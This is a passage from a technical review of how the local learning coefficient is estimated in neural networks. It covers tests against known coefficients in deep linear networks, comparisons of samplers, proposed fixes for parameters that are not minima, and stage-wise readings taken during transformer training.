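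Like the volume, the effective coefficient depends on the choice of coordinates at any finite scale. Suppose a direction has ten times the cutoff curvature, so that it contributes 0.45 to the LLC estimate. Measuring that parameter in units ten times smaller multiplies its value by 10 and divides its curvature by 100. With γ unchanged, the direction now contributes 0.045, although the network computes the same functions.

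## Tests against known coefficients

Aoyagi's formula gives exact learning coefficients for deep linear networks, the largest models for which they are known, so most tests of the LLC estimate use these networks. The first such test compared a local estimate with the formula's global coefficient and used noiseless data, both of which weaken it.

### Networks with up to 100 million parameters

Furman and Lau ran this test in 2024, and Lau and colleagues included it in the later version of their paper. For each network, they chose the number of weight matrices and the width of every layer at random, and filled the matrices with normally distributed numbers. They then reduced each matrix, with probability one half, to a random rank, so that some of the true maps would have low rank. The resulting matrices defined the true map and were also the parameter w* at which they estimated the coefficient.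 They drew inputs uniformly between −10 and 10 and used the network's exact outputs as targets.

The tests used stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) with γ = 1 and batches of 500 examples, and averaged the loss over the last 10 percent of each chain.

| Parameters (order of magnitude) | Weight matrices | Widths | n | Sampler steps | Runs | Drift in a flat direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
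| 1,000 | 2–5 | 5–50 | 10⁵ | 10,000 | 99 | 0.07 |
| 10,000 | 2–10 | 5–100 | 10⁵ | 10,000 | 100 | 0.07 |
| 100,000 | 2–10 | 50–500 | 10⁶ | 50,000 | 100 | 0.07 |
| 1 million | 5–20 | 100–1,000 | 10⁶ | 50,000 | 99 | 0.05 |
| 10 million | 2–20 | 500–2,000 | 10⁶ | 50,000 | 93 | 0.03 |
| 100 million | 2–40 | 500–3,000 | 10⁶ | 50,000 | 54 | 0.03 |

The estimates lie close to Aoyagi's values at all six sizes. Lau and colleagues plot the relative error (λ − λ̂)/λ for each size but report no averages. The logarithmic axes of their main plot span several orders of magnitude, so an error of 10 percent is hard to see.

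The agreement shows that the estimate doesn't simply follow half the parameter count. Twenty 1,000×1,000 matrices have 20 million parameters, but λ is at most 500,000, half the number of entries in their product. An estimate equal to half the parameter count would be at least 20 times too high.

The number of runs at each size depended on the available computing power and on how many chains diverged. The two papers do not separate these causes, so although the largest size has 54 runs instead of 100, it is unclear how many of the missing 46 diverged. Dropping diverged chains also biases the results toward networks whose surroundings are easy to sample.

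Furman and Lau tuned the sampler once per model size, mainly by adjusting the step size. Steps too small leave the chain short of equilibrium and make the estimate too low, while steps too large cause numerical errors that raise it. They checked the step size by calculating how often a sampler with an accept-or-reject rule would have accepted the same steps, and they recommend an average acceptance rate between 0.9 and 0.95. (The printed advice to increase the step size when acceptance is too low is backwards.) With one setting per model size, some runs had much lower acceptance, a sign that their estimates may be poor.

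### How far the sampler moved

The last column of the table follows from the published settings. In a direction where the loss is flat, each step of size η adds Gaussian noise of variance η, so after T steps the sampler has typically drifted √(ηT) from w*. For the largest networks, η is 2 × 10⁻⁸ and T is 50,000, so the distance is about 0.03. The Gaussian pull with γ = 1 would allow a distance of 1, but the sampler would need tens of millions of steps to get that far.

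In these runs, then, the length of the chain did most of the localizing. It also determined which curved directions the estimate could include. If the pull is negligible, a direction of curvature h contributes

½ · [1 − exp(−ηT nβh)]

after T steps. The contribution is small when h is well below 1/(ηT nβ), which is about 0.014 for the largest networks. The cutoff γ/(nβ) from the Gaussian is a thousand times lower. Since the estimates came out close to the theoretical values, most of the directions that matter probably had curvatures above 0.014. The wide range of inputs helped, because inputs between −10 and 10 make every curvature 100 times larger than inputs between −1 and 1 would. A network with weaker curvature could give a much lower estimate at the same γ and β, even though its chain would look stable.

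### A global answer for a local estimate

Aoyagi's value is the smallest local coefficient at any optimal parameter, and the coefficient at the randomly drawn w* can be larger. For two 100×100 matrices, the first invertible and the second reduced to rank 20, the local coefficient is 5,000, as in the earlier example with ten matrices, while Aoyagi's formula gives 4,200. A perfect local estimate would therefore look 19 percent too high when compared with Aoyagi's value.

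Such cases were common in the experiment. With two matrices, exactly one is selected for rank reduction half the time. If the new rank is uniform between 0 and 100, the local coefficient exceeds the global one by about 10 percent on average. In deeper networks, the gap depends on how many matrices have reduced rank and where they are.

Because the local value is never below the global one, accurate estimates should lie on or above the line of perfect agreement. A sampler that underestimated by 10 percent could move many points closer to the line. The test therefore supports the estimate to within perhaps 10 or 20 percent, but cannot support a claim of higher accuracy. Furman and Lau acknowledge that their minima might not share the global value.

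### Estimates at trained parameters

In practice no one knows the true minimum w*, so researchers estimate the coefficient at the point where training stopped. Lau and colleagues tested this substitution by training the linear networks with 50,000 steps of stochastic gradient descent, at a learning rate of 0.01 and momentum of 0.9, and then sampling around the endpoint. The estimates were again close to Aoyagi's values. Using the same data for training and estimation, which had concerned them, had no visible effect. This appears to be the only direct test of a training endpoint against a known coefficient.

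Reusing the data almost certainly caused no bias in this experiment. Let B be the true matrix and W the product of the network's matrices. Without noise, the training loss is proportional to the average of |(W − B)x_i|² over the inputs x_i. The experiment had at least 100,000 random inputs and no layer wider than 3,000, so the inputs span the whole input space. The training loss is therefore zero only if W = B, so it has exactly the same minima as the population loss.

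If the targets were noisy, the W that best fits the data would differ from B and would generally have the highest rank the network allows, even when B has low rank. The endpoint might then lie near a different kind of minimum, with a different coefficient. The experiment doesn't include noisy targets, the case in which using the data twice would matter.

Comparing estimates with known coefficients does test whether training had gone far enough. If the loss at the endpoint exceeds the nearby minimum by δ, the sampler can move downhill, which lowers the estimate by up to nβδ. At a million samples nβ is about 72,000, so an excess of only 0.001 could lower the estimate by 72. After 50,000 steps the remaining excess was evidently too small to matter for most of these networks, but we can't assume the same for a language model partway through training.

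### Small nonlinear networks and toy losses

Furman and Lau also tested a ReLU network with ten inputs, two hidden layers of 20 units and ten outputs. Its coefficient is unknown, so they compared SGLD with a more exact sampler, the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA). MALA computes each gradient on the full dataset and accepts or rejects each step to correct numerical errors. The two samplers gave nearly the same estimates for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. SGLD, with batches of 32, was much faster on the larger datasets.

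Small batches and uncorrected steps therefore did little harm here. But both samplers started at the same true parameter and used the same temperature and step size, so any bias from those choices would affect both. The data were again free of noise, which favors small batches because the network at w* fits every example exactly and the gradient is zero on every batch. With noisy targets, different batches would move the sampler in different directions even at the minimum.

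A third experiment tested whether the estimate, like λ itself, is unaffected by rescaling the weights of a ReLU network. Furman and Lau varied the scaling factor over eight orders of magnitude, and the estimate stayed constant within its statistical error. However, they set each layer's step size by hand to compensate for the rescaling. Apart from the Gaussian pull, the sampler then takes the same steps as in the original network, so the result is almost guaranteed. The experiment does not show that an ordinary sampler with a single step size would give a constant estimate.

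The earliest checks used toy losses with two parameters. In the 2023 version of their paper, Lau and colleagues compared the estimates at two critical points with known coefficients. The average estimates were in the right order, which was the stated aim. Lau and colleagues did not yet claim that the method recovered exact values in large networks.

### Comparing samplers at known local values

Hitchcock and Hoogland removed the main ambiguity of the linear network test by using minima with known local coefficients. They started with matrices of zeros and ones, in networks with layers of equal width, then randomly changed the basis of every layer to make the weights more realistic. Their "special" parameters are the most degenerate, and Aoyagi's value is exact there. Their "generic" parameters are usually less degenerate.

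They compared five samplers: SGLD, two versions that adapt the step size of each parameter to its recent gradients (RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD), and two that use momentum (SGHMC and SGNHT). They ran each with a million samples, γ = 1 and 50,000 steps, on 100 random problems per setting. Unlike the earlier test, their setup includes noise in the targets.

In networks of up to about 10,000 parameters, where they could test both kinds of minimum, the results depended on the degeneracy:

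| Sampler | Special minima | Generic minima |
|---|---|---|
| SGLD | too low, with high variance | accurate |
| RMSPropSGLD | slightly too high | consistently too high |
| AdamSGLD | slightly too high | consistently too high |
| SGHMC and SGNHT | accurate on average, less precise | accurate and more precise |

All five samplers had higher variance at the special minima. The underestimate from SGLD matters most for the earlier experiments, which used the same sampler. Multiplicity does not explain the underestimate, because m is at most 7 in networks this small, which to leading order lowers the estimate by about half a unit, while most of the coefficients are above 100. Chains that are too short could contribute, because the loss near a special minimum has more directions in which it rises only at higher order, and the sampler must travel further for the estimate to reflect them. But larger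 steps did not help much and made more chains fail. Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for the overestimates from the two adaptive samplers.

These biases can distort comparisons between networks. If the SGLD estimate is accurate at one minimum and too low at a more degenerate one, the estimated difference between them will be too large. Their order will still be right, but a change in the estimate during training could come partly from a change in the sampler's error.

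At larger sizes, from 100,000 to 100 million parameters, tests were possible only at special minima. Every sampler had an average error near zero at some step size, but many SGLD chains diverged at those settings. The adaptive samplers, RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and ordered pairs of networks correctly more often. Their advantage was clear at 10 million parameters, smaller at 100 million, and uncertain at 100,000. They often ordered networks correctly even at step sizes too small to give accurate values, which is useful when only the direction of a change matters.

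In their comparison of special and generic minima, Hitchcock and Hoogland chose each sampler's step size by its average accuracy against the known coefficients. This is impossible for a trained language model, whose true coefficient is unknown, so the user needs some other sign that the settings are wrong. With RMSPropSGLD, excessive step sizes make the loss spike and the estimates rise far above d/2, the theoretical maximum. AdamSGLD gets worse gradually, with no obvious sign in the loss. Hitchcock and Hoogland also applied SGLD and RMSPropSGLD to an attention head in a small transformer. RMSPropSGLD gave more consistent curves across step sizes, but this does not show that its estimates were accurate, especially since they were consistently too high at generic minima.

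### Why success is not guaranteed

No existing theorem guarantees that these samplers converge in deep linear networks. The usual proofs assume that the gradient grows no faster than linearly with distance. Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that the training loss of a network with N weight matrices is a polynomial of degree 2N, so this assumption fails when N is greater than 1.

A one-parameter example shows how a chain can diverge. For the loss w⁴, a gradient step changes w by −2ηnβw³. If w² is above 1/(ηnβ), the step overshoots zero and lands further from it than it started, and the next step is even larger. At the settings for the largest networks, this happens when |w| is above about 26. For w⁴⁰, which has the same degree as the loss of a network with 20 matrices, the threshold is about 1.1. A chain can give good estimates while it stays near its starting point and still diverge if it runs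 long enough. The theory does not yet explain what region such a chain effectively samples.

Linear networks also lack some kinds of degeneracy, because their coefficients always equal half the local codimension of the optimal set. A loss such as x²y⁴, whose coefficient at the origin is a quarter of the codimension, therefore tests a kind of degeneracy that no linear network has. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues propose their exact algorithm as a source of such tests and provide an implementation, but it is limited to two parameters.

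Furman and Lau claim accuracy only for linear networks and say that testing nonlinear ones must wait for new exact results. Some exact results already exist for networks with one hidden layer. For example, in the earlier network with 100 tanh units, λ is exactly 5 at the origin, but none of these experiments tested the estimate there.

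## Parameters that are not minima: what the definition gives and proposed repairs

The networks in these tests were at a constructed minimum or had trained long enough to come very close to one. Most networks that people want to study have not reached a minimum of the population loss L. Training usually stops while the loss is still falling. It also lowers L_n rather than L, whose minimum is in a slightly different place. In a regular model with d parameters, the population loss at the minimum of L_n is about d/(2n) above its lowest value. Stochastic gradient descent also uses a random batch at every step, so the parameter keeps moving after the average loss has leveled off. In a quadratic bowl with a small learning rate, the average loss stays above the minimum by a quarter of the learning rate times the total variance of the batch gradient.

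Penalties on large weights have a similar effect. Lau and colleagues trained some image classifiers with a penalty c|w|² and left it out of the loss when they estimated the coefficient. If such training converges, the gradient of the unpenalized loss L_n at the final weights is −2cw instead of zero.

### The definition on a slope

If L has a nonzero gradient at w*, the loss is lower than at w* in roughly half of a small ball around it, so V(ε) does not shrink to zero as ε → 0 and the exponent is 0. The definition therefore does not distinguish w* from a parameter in a completely flat region, where the exponent is also 0. The toy model of superposition has such a region, where no output ever switches on.

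One could instead measure the volume of parameters whose loss is within ε of L(w*) on either side. These parameters form a layer about 2ε/|g| thick between two level surfaces. The layer's volume is proportional to ε, so the exponent is 1 regardless of the number of parameters.

At a saddle, this version gives an exponent of at most 1. Every ball around a saddle contains points with higher and lower loss, so the surface where L equals L(w*) divides the ball. If the gradient is at most G in the ball, every point less than ε/G from that surface has a loss within ε of L(w*), and the volume of these points is at least proportional to ε. For the tanh network whose true function is tanh(x), the loss near the origin differs from its value there by roughly a multiple of ab, so the exponent is 1 and the multiplicity is 2. For the squaring network whose true function is x², the difference is roughly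 a multiple of a²b, so the exponent is 1/2.

The free energy gives a third answer. In a ball of small radius ρ around a point on a slope, the loss is lowest at the ball's furthest downhill point, where it is about ρ|g| below L(w*). The parameters with loss within ε of this minimum fill a cap of the ball, whose volume shrinks like ε^((d+1)/2). The coefficient of log n is therefore (d+1)/2, which is higher than the d/2 of a regular model and comes entirely from the shape of the ball.

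### The estimate on a slope

The LLC estimate still has a value at such a point, because one can start the sampler anywhere. Near a quadratic minimum, the earlier formula gave each direction's contribution in terms of its curvature h. Now suppose that the training loss also has a slope g in that direction, so that moving by u changes it by gu + ½hu². The localized posterior is still Gaussian. With A = nβh + γ, its variance is 1/A and its mean is −nβg/A, somewhat downhill from w*. Averaging the change in loss and multiplying by nβ gives

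½ · nβh/A − (nβg)²(nβh + 2γ)/(2A²).

The first term is the old contribution. The second is never positive when h is positive, and it comes from the shift of the posterior toward lower loss. If γ is small, the expression is close to

½ − nβ · g²/(2h),

where g²/(2h) is the amount by which the loss at w* exceeds the loss at the bottom of the bowl. Summed over all directions, the second term gives the reduction of nβδ already mentioned for training endpoints, where δ is the total excess loss. The estimate is then λ − nβδ, which is negative when δ is larger than λ/(nβ).

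With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and β = 1/log n, nβ is about 4,600, so an excess loss of 0.01 lowers the estimate by about 46. This would make the estimate for a network with a coefficient of 20 negative, which is obviously wrong, but for a network with a coefficient of 5,000 it would be an error of about one percent and would go unnoticed.

Directions in which the loss curves downward, as at a saddle, also lower the estimate. If h = −k, g = 0 and γ is larger than nβk, the contribution is −½ · nβk/(γ − nβk). This is −½ when γ is twice nβk and tends to minus infinity as γ approaches nβk. If γ is less than nβk, the quadratic approximation has no equilibrium, and the chain moves away until the loss curves upward again or the run ends.

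Lau and colleagues suggest smaller steps, shorter chains or a stronger pull when estimates come out negative, and warn that each has drawbacks. When the pull is very strong, both terms of the formula shrink in proportion to 1/γ, so increasing γ further brings the estimate closer to zero but does not change its sign. The estimate is then positive only if 2nβ|g|² is smaller than the sum of all the curvatures. Shortening the chain has a similar effect. If the pull is negligible, T steps of size η multiply both terms in a given direction by the same factor, 1 − exp(−ηTnβh).

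A short chain can still help if the remaining excess loss lies in weakly curved directions, where both training and the sampler move slowly. In one set of image classifier runs, Lau and colleagues used 3,000 steps of size 2 × 10⁻⁷. Without its noise, such a chain would move about as far downhill as 28 ordinary training steps at a learning rate of 0.05. At a checkpoint thousands of steps into training, 28 more steps seldom lower the loss much. But the chain quickly removes the excess loss that gradient noise causes in steep directions.

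### Negative estimates in practice

Lau and colleagues got some negative estimates in these experiments. They removed them by hand, along with the chains that diverged, and report that such cases were rare. Removing negative estimates catches only errors large enough to push an estimate below zero, so an estimate that the same effect lowers from 300 to 250 stays in the data.

In *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, David Barajas-Solano trained a small network to solve a heat equation, using the mean squared error in the equation as the loss. Treating this loss as a negative log-likelihood requires dividing it by 2σ², where σ is an assumed noise level, so a smaller σ has the same effect as a larger nβ. With σ = 0.01, the estimates were often negative. Barajas-Solano rejected this setting and used σ = 1, which gave estimates of about 9.5 at the end of every training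 run. Estimates from early checkpoints were smaller, but he warns against reading them as lower complexity because the network had not reached a minimum.

Increasing σ helped because it made the estimate much less sensitive to small errors. The estimates used 256 points, so nβ was about 46. An excess squared error of 0.0001 therefore lowers the estimate by about 23 when σ = 0.01, but only by about 0.002 when σ = 1. However, an estimate of 9.5 at σ = 1 means that the sampled networks had an average squared error of about 0.4, which is about 20,000 times the error of a trained network in this experiment. The estimate therefore describes a very coarse scale, at which most of the sampled networks no longer solved the equation well.

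### A different potential

Large transformers usually give positive and stable estimates, even early in training. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated the coefficient throughout the training of a language model with about 3 million parameters. They found it surprising that the method works far from a minimum, where one would expect the chains to follow the directions in which the loss falls. The estimates were stable as long as the pull toward the starting point was strong enough. When it was too weak, some chains escaped to regions with lower loss.

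Their settings explain part of this stability. They used nβ = m/log m, where m = 100 is the batch size, so nβ was only about 22. An excess loss of 0.01 then lowers the estimate by at most 0.2 instead of 46. With γ = 100, the estimate stays positive in the strong-pull limit if the curvatures sum to more than about 43 times the squared length of the gradient. These settings also put the cutoff γ/(nβ) at about 4.6, so directions with much lower curvature contribute little to the estimate.

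Hoogland and colleagues suggest another explanation but leave it as an open problem. The estimate may be the coefficient of "a different potential to the population loss", a function with a critical point at the current parameter. They imagine training as a slowly changing equilibrium and connect this idea with the biologist Conrad Waddington's work on how organisms develop.

Such a function always exists, because subtracting the linear part g·(w − w*) from L leaves a function with a critical point at w* and the same curvatures. But the sampler does not use this function, since its steps follow the full gradient of L. The suggestion explains the estimates only if the data or the training process determines the potential and sampling from L gives nearly the same result as sampling from the potential.

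### Patterns the network has not learned

*Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, by Zhongtian Chen and Daniel Murfet, proposes a specific potential. The probabilities q(y|x) that a piece of text y follows a context x form a table. A singular value decomposition writes this table as a sum of patterns, or "modes", each linking a group of contexts to a group of continuations with a certain strength. In a large text collection, for example, one strong mode links contexts such as "in response" and "in order" to the word "to". If a token x is always followed by y, and y never follows anything else, the pair forms its own mode. The strength of this mode is the square root of the pair's probability, so rare patterns are weak modes.

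Dropping all modes below some strength may leave a table with negative entries. Chen and Murfet therefore take the closest probability distribution, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, that one can build from the modes they keep. They call it the effective true distribution. Its population loss is L′. If the network has learned the strong modes but not the weak ones, its parameter may be close to a minimum of L′ even though it is not a minimum of L.

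Their theorem compares two runs of the sampler that start at the same point and use the same random noise. One follows the gradient of L_n and the other the gradient of the corresponding loss for data from the effective distribution. The theorem makes the following assumptions about a region that contains both chains:

- The gradients of L and L′ differ by less than a constant a.
- The values of L and L′ differ by less than a constant b.
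- The loss changes by at most Q per unit of distance, and its gradient by at most M.
- The pull outweighs the curvature, so γ is larger than nβM.

At each step of size η, the difference between the gradients moves the chains apart by at most ½ηnβa. Curvature can widen an existing gap by a fraction ½ηnβM, while the pull narrows it by a fraction ½ηγ. Because the pull is stronger, the gap never exceeds nβa/(γ − nβM). Multiplying this distance by nβQ bounds its effect on the estimate, and the direct difference between the two losses adds at most 2nβb. With a constant step size and enough data, the two LLC estimates therefore differ by less than

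(nβ)²Qa/(γ − nβM) + 2nβb,

apart from arbitrarily small terms and with a probability close to 1. The proof also needs large batches, which Chen and Murfet call a weakness, since the sampler normally uses small ones.

They check the assumptions against settings for Pythia-6.9B, a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, where nβ = 10 and γ = 300. With these settings, the pull outweighs the curvature only if M is below 30. They found no measurements for large transformers, but the largest curvature in one trained image network with 270,000 parameters was about 150. If M were 20 and Q were 10, the bound would be 10a + 20b. Guaranteeing an error of at most 1 would then require, for example, a = 0.05 and b = 0.025. Chen and Murfet do not measure a or b. They argue that b can be small by treating every dropped mode as a pair of texts that occur only together.

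When every curvature is below γ/(nβ), as the condition on the pull requires, each direction contributes less than 1/4 to the estimate near a quadratic minimum, instead of 1/2. So, as far as the quadratic approximation holds, the theorem applies only where the estimate for either loss is less than half of λ. It shows that the two estimates agree with each other, but not that they agree with a learning coefficient.

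The theorem also does not show that w* is a minimum of L′, and Chen and Murfet say that they "do not completely resolve this point". If w* is a minimum of L′, the gradient of L at w* must be shorter than a, so the theorem can explain stable estimates only where that gradient is small. One could test the idea directly by generating text from the effective distribution and measuring the gradient at a checkpoint, but Chen and Murfet do not report such a test.

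A larger β brings rarer patterns into the estimate because the bound contains the factor nβ. When β grows, a and b must shrink to keep the bound the same, so the effective distribution has to include weaker modes. Even if all the assumptions hold, the coefficient is for L′ and for data that nobody trained on. Changing the true distribution can change the coefficient at a parameter even when the model stays the same, as it did for the Gaussian with mean 1 + w² − w³.

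### Divergence from the network's own outputs

One can also make w* a minimum by replacing the truth with the network itself. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the "behavioral loss" of a parameter w as the average squared difference between its outputs and those of w*:

L_B(w) = (1/n) Σ |f(x_i, w) − f(x_i, w*)|².

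For language models, Bushnaq and colleagues suggest the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, by Adam Scherlis and Nora Belrose, uses the divergence from the predictions at w* to the predictions at w, averaged over inputs, which we can call the self-divergence. Both functions are zero at w* and never negative, and neither uses the correct answers. Bushnaq and colleagues also made the change because two parameters can have the same average loss and still compute different functions, and the original loss would count them as equivalent.

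The self-divergence is K(w) when the true distribution is the network's own distribution at w*. Since w* then matches the true distribution, the theory applies without the difficulties that arise at other local minima. All parameters with zero self-divergence compute the same function on the chosen inputs. The coefficient measures how hard it is to determine the network's parameters from its own outputs.

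The squaring network shows how the definitions differ. It computes a²b x², and the true function here is x².

| Parameter (a, b) | Position | Exponent of L − L(w*) | Exponent of the absolute difference | Self-divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | saddle | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| (½, ½) | slope | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| (1, 1) | minimum | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

At (1, 1) the network reproduces the truth, so the self-divergence equals K and the two coefficients agree. At a minimum that does not reproduce the truth, they can differ in either direction. Bushnaq and colleagues state that the behavioral coefficient is at least as high as the coefficient of the training loss, because computing the same function is a stricter requirement than having the same loss. This holds for the circle of equally good Gaussians described earlier, where moving along the circle changes the distribution but not L, so the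 coefficient is 1/2 for L and 1 for the self-divergence.

The inequality fails for the Gaussian with mean 1 + w² − w³ when the true mean is 0. At w = 0, the coefficient of L is 1/2, but the self-divergence is ½(w² − w³)², which rises like w⁴ and has coefficient 1/4. The argument for the inequality compares only the parameters at which each function is zero, while the coefficient also depends on how fast the functions rise around them. If relatively finite variance holds and the densities stay within constant factors of one another, the self-divergence is at most a constant times L(w) − L(w*). Its coefficient is then at most that of L.

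The self-divergence coefficient also cannot replace λ(w*) for comparing free energies. The posterior for the real data depends on how L changes around each parameter, and the self-divergence contains no information about L. A network that predicts poorly can have the same coefficient as one that predicts well.

An estimate based on self-divergence also cannot be negative, because it is an average of non-negative numbers. This removes a warning, since a negative estimate is a sign that w* is not a minimum or that the sampler has failed.

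### Why self-divergence needs a finite scale

In the limit of zero tolerance, the self-divergence coefficient is the same at almost every parameter. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) proves that it is half the rank of the derivative of the map from weights to predictions, provided this rank is constant near the parameter. In an analytic network, the rank is at its maximum except on a set of parameters with zero volume. Training almost never ends on that set, so the limit gives little information about what a network has learned.

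For example, the tanh network at (0.1, 0.1) has a self-divergence coefficient of 1, the regular value for two parameters. But moving to (0.05, 0.2), which keeps the product ab the same, changes the outputs so little that the self-divergence is only about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. At any realistic scale, only the product matters, so the effective coefficient is 1/2.

Bushnaq and colleagues therefore keep the tolerance ε finite. They define the effective parameter count as twice the effective learning coefficient of the behavioral loss. ε should be large enough to cover differences that amount to noise, such as those between networks trained on the same task from different random starting points. They call the choice of ε an open problem.

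Scherlis and Belrose measured how the volume of parameters with self-divergence below a tolerance changes with that tolerance in the language model Pythia 31M. On logarithmic axes, the slope was consistent with half the parameter count, the value for a regular model. They attribute this either to their use of self-divergence or to the Gaussian measure they use for volume, which limits how much flat directions can contribute.

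Their method may also be responsible. It picks random directions from w* and measures the distance along each at which the self-divergence exceeds ε. If the divergence rises quadratically along a line, that distance is proportional to √ε, and raising it to the power of the number of parameters, N, gives ε^(N/2). A random direction almost always has some component along a curved direction, so the method could find a slope of N/2 even if millions of directions were flat. Lines that stay within the flat directions would lower the slope, but they are so rare that a sample of a thousand directions is very unlikely to include one.

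Estimates that use a Langevin sampler with the self-divergence still depend on the strength of the pull. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) applies the method to small subspaces of a language model's parameters and notes that too strong a pull hides the volume in every direction. Ji and colleagues moved the weights of one attention head or one feedforward block at a time in the billion-parameter model Pythia-1B. At the usual settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. When the pull was strong enough to preserve the predictions, it alone determined the samples. Ji and colleagues therefore restrict the samples to an explicit region in which the predictions stay nearly the same, and calculate the quadratic approximation on the same samples to see how much of each estimate comes from curvature.

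## Readings from networks during training

Since the true coefficient of most trained networks is unknown, researchers can only check whether their estimates are similar across training runs and whether they change when the network's behavior changes.

### Two transformers

Hoogland and colleagues followed two transformers through training. One is the language model with two layers of attention heads and about 3 million parameters. The other has about 50,000 parameters and performs linear regression in context. Each of its inputs lists example pairs (x, y) from a new random linear function, and the network must predict y for the next x.

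The language model estimates used 20 chains of 200 steps at every checkpoint. Because the loss is an average over tokens, setting nβ to about 22 means the posterior reflects about as much evidence as 22 tokens of text. The strength of the pull toward the checkpoint's weights, γ, is uncertain because the paper's text gives 100 and its table of settings gives 200. The cutoff γ/(nβ) is 4.6 if γ was 100 and 9.2 if it was 200.

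The readings for the regression network came from 10 chains of 5,000 steps, with the first 1,000 steps discarded. The listed settings correspond to nβ and γ of about 67 each, which gives a cutoff of 1.

They then smoothed the curve of estimates and placed the boundaries between training stages where its slope against the logarithm of training time was close to zero.

| Stage | Training steps | Main change in the network |
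|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | predicts the next token from the current one |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | learns common longer sequences and uses token positions |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | some heads begin to attend to the previous token |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | induction heads form, which continue sequences seen earlier in the text |
| LM5 | after 17,000 | none found |
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | predicts zero whatever the examples |
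| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | learns to use the examples |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | gets worse on unusually large inputs |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | gets worse on such inputs, while more normalization weights go to zero |
| LR5 | after 320,000 | none found |

The estimate falls in LM3, LR3 and LR4. The exact stage boundaries depend on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing and the threshold for calling a slope flat. The overall pattern is more robust. Hoogland and colleagues found the first four stages in all five training runs of the language model, and the five regression runs hardly differed.

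In the regression network, many weights in the final normalization layer go to zero during LR3 and LR4, and the output weights collapse in a similar way. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that these changes explain part of the decrease in the local learning coefficient.

Such a collapse can lower the estimate without lowering λ. Suppose the loss is ½(xy − c)², where x is a normalization weight and y is an output weight. Then λ is 1/2 both at (1, 1) when c = 1 and at the origin when c = 0, although the multiplicity at the origin is 2. But at nβ = γ = 67, the estimate is about 0.33 at (1, 1) and 0.007 at the origin, where the pull keeps both weights so small that their product barely affects the loss. In the real network, λ may fall too, because the weights that feed a collapsed dimension no longer affect the output. The estimates alone are not enough to separate the two effects.

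Hoogland and colleagues also computed the trace of the regression network's Hessian, which is the sum of its curvatures, and the largest single curvature. These statistics showed only one of the four stage boundaries, and after about step 120,000 they rose while the estimate kept falling. The estimate is therefore not just a measure of total curvature, but this doesn't prove that it detects higher-order degeneracy, because the estimate and the trace can differ even in a quadratic bowl. With a cutoff of 1, ten directions of curvature 1 contribute 2.5 to the estimate, while a single direction of curvature 20 contributes only 0.48, although it adds twice as much to the trace.

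### Changing the sampler's settings

Hoogland and colleagues recommend the weakest pull that keeps chains from escaping to lower loss and the largest workable β, up to 1/log n. They chose settings by a sweep at the final checkpoint, then tested them at some earlier checkpoints, where chains can diverge even if they are stable at the final one.

This procedure finds settings at which the sampler runs well. It does not search for a range in which the estimate stops depending on γ and β, and such a range may not exist. In directions well below the cutoff, doubling γ halves their contribution to the estimate. The discrepancy between γ = 100 and γ = 200 for the language model could therefore change its readings by almost a factor of two.

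The estimates changed little with batch size, or with dataset size above a certain threshold. However, Hoogland and colleagues kept nβ fixed when they varied the dataset size. At the standard β = 1/log n, the regression network's million samples would give an nβ of about 76,000, more than 1,000 times the value they used. The test therefore shows that the sample represents the population loss well enough at this coarse scale, but not that the estimate has reached its limit for large n.

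They also reset the random seed at each checkpoint, so every chain received the same batches and noise. This made the curves smoother without changing their overall shape. For the regression network, repeating the estimates with different seeds gave a standard deviation of only 4.2, averaged over training. Such repeats measure random error, but not a bias that affects every chain in the same way.

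The theory requires independent samples, but a transformer makes a prediction at every position in a text, and these overlapping predictions are not independent. Estimates based on a proper likelihood ranked the regression checkpoints in the same order as estimates based on the usual loss. The values were also almost the same, except at the last checkpoint, where the usual loss gave a higher estimate.

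### Single attention heads

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) applied the estimate to individual heads of the same language model. For a "weight-refined" estimate, the sampler moves only one head's weights. A "data-refined" estimate uses the loss on different data, such as computer code. The paper used nβ = 30 and γ = 200, which gives a cutoff of 6.7.

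The curves for the 16 heads form groups that match what the heads do at the end of training. In the second layer, the induction heads, which follow a simple rule, have low final values, and heads that memorized more token sequences have higher ones. The two induction heads have almost the same final value on general text, but one has a clearly higher value on code. An independent check by Wang and colleagues supports the result on code. When they disabled each of these two heads, the one with the higher value on code mattered more for repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters.

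The groups also appeared in three more training runs, with a few exceptions. The estimate for the whole network was less consistent, and in some runs it did not fall at LM3. Hoogland and colleagues had found that stage in all five of their runs, so it is unclear how typical the fall is.

Wang and colleagues say that they cannot guarantee that the values are accurate but have "reason to believe" that their order is correct. Hitchcock and Hoogland's tests on linear networks partly support this, since samplers often ordered the networks correctly even when the values were wrong. But a high cutoff can reverse the order. Suppose one head has 100 directions of curvature 1 and another has 60 directions of curvature 20. Their coefficients are 50 and 30, but at these settings the estimates are 6.5 and 22.5.

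At the end of training, the order of the heads by estimated local learning coefficient was close to their order by ablation, which measures how much the loss rises when a head's output is replaced by its output on a different input. Both orders were similar to the order by Hessian trace. If most curvatures lie below the cutoff, the estimate should rank the heads much as the trace does, because it is then roughly nβ/(2γ) times the trace.

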